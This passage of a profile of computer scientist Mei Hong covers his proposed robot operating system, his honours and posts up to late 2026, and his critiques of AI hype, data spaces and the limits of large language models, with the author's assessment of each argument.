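Suppose a robot is given the same errand. If the application controls the motors directly, its programmer must specify how far each joint turns, and a robot with a different arm needs a new program. With an operating system of the kind Mei proposes, the application would send a request such as "go to the shop" or "pick up the bottle". The maker of each robot would supply the virtualisation, which is the software that translates these requests into movements of that robot's wheels, legs or fingers. The management software would determine what happens when two tasks need the same arm, or when the robot must stop because a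 child has run in front of it.

The errand uses all four functions. The robot senses the shelf through its camera and the position of its arm through the joints. It connects to a map service and perhaps to the shop's stock system. It works out which object is the bottle and whether the way to it is clear, then controls its arm to pick the bottle up. It must then sense again, because the bottle may have slipped. Mei calls this a closed loop, and says that a true embodied system will in the long run need its "cerebrum" and "cerebellum" to work together. In people, the cerebrum plans and the cerebellum helps coordinate movement. A robot can spend several seconds choosing a shop, but it must correct a slipping grip in a fraction of a second, so the operating system has to keep movement control from waiting for planning.

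The separation between applications and hardware has limits. A robot with a suction cup may be able to lift the bottle but not unscrew the cap, and no software interface can change that. The application would need a way to check what a robot can do before making a plan. ROS also already gives developers a common framework and reusable software, so a new operating system would have to offer something more, most likely in coordinating planning with movement or in connecting to outside services. One could test such a system by running the same unchanged application on robots from several makers, then counting how often it fails and how much code each maker had to write.

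### Honours since 2020

Most of the honours Mei received in these years were for software engineering in general. In 2020 the IEEE Computer Society's technical council on software engineering gave him its Distinguished Synergy Award. In 2022 he won the Tan Kah Kee Science Award for information technology, a Chinese prize with separate awards for different sciences. He had sat on the information technology award's panel from 2014 to 2018. Peking University lists both honours without citations, so it is unclear which work they recognised.

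In January 2023, the ACM announced that it had elected him to its 2022 class of 57 Fellows "for contributions to software engineering research and translation, and establishing research standards in China". Translation here means turning research into something people can use. The citation fits Jade Bird and the later middleware better than it fits the ubiquitous operating system.

### Posts in late 2026

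Mei is still active in data science as well as operating systems. On 15 and 16 August 2026 he, Tan Tieniu, Guo Huadong and Xu Zongben were the executive chairs of a CAS forum on data science and its applications, held at Nanjing University's Suzhou campus. According to *China Science Daily* (2026), 20 academicians and 74 other experts attended, and the sessions covered theory and algorithms, applications and systems, and security and governance. Mei is not listed among the 12 academicians who gave reports, and Tan delivered the closing summary. The forum opened on the day of Mei's robot talk in Chongqing, more than a thousand kilometres away, so he may have attended only part of it.

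His permanent posts are harder to establish because several official pages are years out of date. Peking University's computer science department and Academia Europaea both still list him as a vice president of the Beijing Institute of Technology and as director of the high-confidence software laboratory, though he may or may not still hold the second post. *Society and industry* still lists him as president of the CCF, so its entry for the advisory board of DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, must date from January 2024 or earlier. Peking University's *Academic journals* and *Governmental committee* mark many posts as "present" but carry no date. Their entries suggest that the first was revised in or after 2020 and the second in or after 2021.

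| Post | Most recent evidence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor at Peking University and head of its division of information science and technology | October 2026 | Current |
| Academician of the CAS | October 2026 | Current |
| Director of the high-confidence software laboratory | Profiles that predate his departure from Beijing Institute of Technology | Unconfirmed |
| Editor-in-chief of *Science China Information Sciences*, since 2018 | Undated list, 2020 or later | Unconfirmed |
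| Adviser to the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*, since 2020 | Undated list, 2020 or later | Unconfirmed |
| Member of the DAMO Academy advisory board, since 2017 | Undated list, January 2024 or earlier | Unconfirmed |
| Chief scientist of the state research programme's expert committee on cloud computing and big data, since 2015 | Undated list, probably 2021 or later | Unconfirmed |
| Head of the national working group on big data standards, since 2014 | Undated list, probably 2021 or later | Unconfirmed |
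| Co-director of a cyberspace security group under the state commission on academic degrees, since 2015 | Undated list, probably 2021 or later | Unconfirmed |

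## His public statements on data and artificial intelligence, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, Mei has often criticised how people in China talk about and use AI. He thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may prove to be among the most important inventions in computing. But he also thinks they have built-in limits, and that people now use them for work that older tools do better.

Much of the record is second-hand. The alumni essay that Sina carried on 10 October 2026 collects his remarks from several years. Its editors say in a note that the direct quotations come from his public speeches and that the arrangement, commentary and advice are the group's own. The essay gives the occasion for only some of the quotations, so the wording and dates still need checking against the original speeches. The records of his December 2024 lecture and August 2025 keynote do not depend on the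 essay.

### The AI bubble

In November 2024 Mei told the second China Science and Technology Ethics Forum that he wanted a period of calm around AI. He had three complaints. The bubble was too big, because AI was still at the peak of the "hype cycle", a curve on which expectations of a new technology soar, collapse and then partly recover. People also generalised from single successes without considering the conditions behind them. A model that reads chest scans well in one hospital, for example, may do badly in another that uses different scanners. Finally, users treated AI as almost divine and asked for things that developers could hardly deliver.

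He took up the subject again on 20 December 2024 in a lecture at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The abstract, HKUST(GZ)'s *Some Criticisms on Current AI Boom* (2024), credits deep learning with "astonishing breakthroughs" but describes the enthusiasm as overheated, and more intense in China than abroad. It also criticizes AI research for following too few technical routes. That would be a problem even if investors had the right expectations, because a field that put all its effort into one method would have little to fall back on if that method stalled.

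The alumni essay presents Mei as one of very few people to ask whether AI should be used for a task, not only whether it can be. More people shared his views on the technical questions. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documented "a chorus of ranking Chinese scientists" who thought it unwise to rely on language models alone to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* names Mei among the Chinese policy elites who have warned of hype about such models.

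### Fuel and flame

In April 2025, at a materials science forum at Peking University, Mei said that AI based on deep learning still worked within the framework of probability and statistics. Despite its power in many fields, he considered it far from true cognitive intelligence. In deep learning, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers until its outputs fit the examples it receives. This is how a language model learns which piece of text is likely to come next.

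Mei compares data to fuel and intelligence to the flame, which grows bigger with more fuel and more beautiful with purer fuel. In another undated remark, he says AI has overtaken people in perception but remains far behind in cognition and action.

His view predates the current chatbots. In a 2020 paper on data science, Cheng, Mei and colleagues wrote that existing AI, whether it follows rules or learns from data, relies on computing power and is essentially a product of computation. They therefore called it "computing intelligence".

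The description is fair, but it does not show that such systems cannot think. The word "statistical" describes how a model learns but leaves open what it has learned. A network trained on sums might memorise the answers or learn a general way to add, and either would be a statistical fit to the same examples. Mei needs a further argument, and he offers one in his remarks on language models.

### Trusted data spaces

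On 29 August 2025, Mei gave a keynote on trusted data spaces at an energy data event during the Big Data Expo in Guiyang, the capital of his home province. These spaces are shared technical and contractual arrangements for exchanging data under agreed controls on its use. According to Economic Daily, China aims to have more than 100 of them by 2028.

Suppose a power company wants to forecast demand, and a firm that runs charging stations for electric cars has useful records. The firm is reluctant to hand over a copy because it would lose control of the data. In a data space, both companies would accept common rules. These might allow the power company to use hourly totals for forecasting for one year, but not to look up individual drivers or resell the data. Software at each end would enforce the rules where possible.

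Mei objected that many places in China treat data spaces as a purely technical project. Technology cannot settle questions of ownership, such as whether a charging record belongs to the driver, the charging firm or the carmaker. He called a data space "essentially a governance architecture", with technology as a supporting tool. As evidence he cited the International Data Spaces Association, an industry body whose main products are a reference architecture, a rulebook and a set of protocols. By his count only the protocols have technical content. This seems to understate the technical content of the reference architecture a little, since it also defines the system, its functions and the information it handles, but his point about ownership does not depend on the count.

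His own proposal nevertheless begins with technology. He wants to build a "Data Switching Service Network" on top of the internet, in which data is an object independent of the business system that produced it. People would then organise the data for each field so that it mirrors physical things and the relations between them. In the example, a model of the city's demand for power would combine the charging records from the firm's billing system with data about substations and roads.

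Like his work on operating systems, the proposal separates a resource from the software that controls it. It would make data easier to move, but the parties would still have to agree on who owns it. Mei said ownership rules need coordinated action by the state, industries and individual organisations. The published highlights of his speech do not include a rule for deciding between rival owners.

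### Data work without large models

At the CCF's annual congress in 2025, Mei objected to bringing AI into every discussion of data. He said that AI was only one way of processing data and that the existing ways should continue. The alumni essay dates the congress to November, but the month is unconfirmed.

He made the point in more detail in Guiyang in August 2026. The theme of that year's expo was tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. According to Xinhua, the organisers' slogan was that tokens were a new path to releasing the value of data. At an event on digital government, Mei asked whether it was right to hand all use of data to large models.

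The essay dates this talk to 27 August. People's Daily gives 28 to 30 August for the expo, so either he spoke the day before it opened or the essay's date is slightly wrong. The headline of a local news item about the digital government event, 多彩贵州网's *以 AI 实现数据 “不搬家” 政府服务更高效* (2026), promotes AI as a way to make government services more efficient without moving the data. Mei's question therefore went somewhat against the mood of the event.

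He answered it with an example. The data project that ordinary Chinese people had felt most over the past decade or so, he said, was the one that spared them from going from office to office to get something done. This was a central aim of the national big data strategy, and it didn't require a large model, because officials only had to link the data they already had.

For example, a mother applying for a school place may have to prove her address. The school office can use her identity number to look up her registered address with a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The query costs almost nothing and gives the same answer each time. A language model could help her find the right form, but using one to look up the address would cost more and could introduce errors.

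Mei also argued that in many specific fields large models do worse than "discriminative" models, which are usually smaller and sort things into categories. An electricity company might use one to check photographs for cracked insulators. He said there was no need to kill a chicken with an ox cleaver, and recommended a mix of methods, including visual analysis, SQL, learning from networks of connections, and learning that tries to separate causes from coincidences. He also wanted symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, to offset the uncertainty in neural networks' output.

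His case is strong for looking up records. It is weaker for discriminative models, because the essay quotes no test results and the comparison can change with each new generation of large models. A database and a language model can also be used together, though his question suggests a choice between them. The model can write the SQL query, run it on the database and explain the result to the mother. The database still supplies the address, but someone has to check that the query retrieves the right one.

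### His argument about language models

The headline of the alumni essay credits Mei with six boundaries for AI, though the numbering is probably the group's. The essay labels three in its discussion of language models and supports each with his words: a model compresses existing material and does not create, its new combinations may be either knowledge or error, and this route does not lead to AGI. Elsewhere in the essay he identifies opacity as a weakness and rejects using large models for all data work.

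The last of these claims comes from his August 2026 talk. The essay gives no date or occasion for the others, or for his highest praise, which is that, on an optimistic view, language models might become the third great milestone in the history of computing, after the computer and the internet. He must have made all these statements before 10 October 2026.

His main argument runs as follows:

1. A language model is a "knowledge base" compressed from existing text.
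2. It can combine the basic elements of that text in new ways, but it does not know what a combination means.
3. Some combinations are knowledge, and others are "hallucinations", or plausible falsehoods.
4. Human experts therefore have to check them.

Suppose a doctor asks a model for a drug that might treat a rare disease. The model connects a paper linking a drug to a protein with another linking that protein to the disease. The suggestion may be a discovery or a mistake, and somebody has to test the drug to find out, because the suggestion would read equally well either way.

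Mei also makes the stronger claim that large models on the current technical path cannot make something out of nothing or do anything beyond human expectations. This does not follow from the four steps, because if some new combinations are knowledge, as he accepts, one of them could be knowledge that nobody expected.

The alumni group tries to close the gap by arguing that compression, by definition, only restates in shorter form what already exists. But a short description can have consequences that its author never worked out. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine every legal game, yet someone who has read them does not know the best move in a difficult position. Finding that move takes search, and it may surprise the person who wrote the rules.

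Mei also objects to the models' opacity. He calls the "black box" their biggest *zhaomen* (罩门), a word from martial arts stories for the one vulnerable spot on an otherwise invincible fighter. A language model computes its answers from billions of numbers that no programmer chose, so an engineer usually cannot trace a mistake to a faulty line of code. Mei had spent much of his career on software whose faults could be traced. In his group's pet shop example, a maintainer could see which component was failing and replace it. A language model that wrongly rejects an insurance claim has no such component to replace. This is a good reason for caution wherever a single decision matters and nobody can easily check it.

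Mei says that current large models cannot lead to AGI because of the underlying logic of how they work. He also expects their capability to reach a ceiling, "very likely" within a few years, although the quality of their output will keep improving. Without a date for the remark, the prediction has no clear deadline. It is also hard to refute, since almost any advance could count as an improvement in quality.

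He argues that competition between large models has become a matter of "data engineering", which does not suit universities, whose task is to explore basic principles. He could be right about this even if he is wrong about the ceiling, because few universities can match the data and computing power of the largest companies.

### Mathematical proof as a test

Mathematics is a good test of these claims, because a proof is valid or invalid no matter who or what wrote it. If a model finds a proof that specialists have sought for decades, it has exceeded their expectations, even if they already believed the theorem.

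Mei could reply that a proof is still a recombination of existing elements, because every step follows a known rule. The same is true of proofs by people, and recombination is not much of a limit if it can produce a construction that experts had missed for years. He could also say that current models do more than compress text, since companies train them further by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. His claim would then apply only to models trained on text alone, not to the systems people use.

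One proof of this kind is therefore enough to refute his claim that large models cannot exceed human expectations, at least in mathematics. It also removes one reason to believe his claim about AGI, but does not settle that claim, because a system can be brilliant at mathematics and poor at other work.

His point about human verification needs a more limited correction. Mathematicians can write proofs as computer code in a language called Lean. A small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A machine can therefore separate a valid mathematical proof from an invalid one without a human expert and without understanding the subject.

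People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted. If someone typed a minus sign in place of a plus in a definition, Lean could accept a correct proof of a different theorem. Checking the definitions is usually much less work than checking the proof. Experts also have to understand a result before they can build on it.

Lean is also a symbolic system of the kind he wanted to combine with neural networks, so developers who use a model to write proofs and Lean to check them are following his recommendation. His argument for human checking is much stronger outside mathematics, because no program can establish from a few fixed rules that a drug works or that an official treated an applicant fairly.

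### Ethics, regulation and human control

The essay's headline also attributes to Mei the phrase "we cannot give way of our own accord" (我们不能主动让位). According to the editors' note, quotation marks are used only for his own words, but the date and occasion of the phrase are uncertain. It suggests that people should not voluntarily hand their role to machines, which fits his view that experts must check what models produce. It does not specify which decisions people should keep or who should enforce the limit. The essay adds that people can accept machines surpassing them in perception but must be extremely careful about cognition. That sentence is not in quotation marks and is probably the group's paraphrase.

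His best-documented remarks on regulation come from the 2025 keynote. He asked whether the industrial-era concept of monopoly still fits internet platforms, how governments should regulate new technologies such as blockchain, and how to protect privacy. He said that big data and AI raise significant social and ethical concerns, that traditional governance no longer meets current needs, and that global frameworks for digital governance are a pressing priority. He made detailed proposals for data but proposed no specific rules for AI.

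At the 2024 ethics forum, Mei said that platforms use algorithms to choose what each person sees, and that this can trap people in an "information cocoon" of similar material. He said his biggest recent frustration was finding nothing worth reading on his phone.

Mei's warnings in these remarks are mostly about people who trust AI too much or use it where a simpler tool would do. None of the remarks addresses catastrophic risk, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon.
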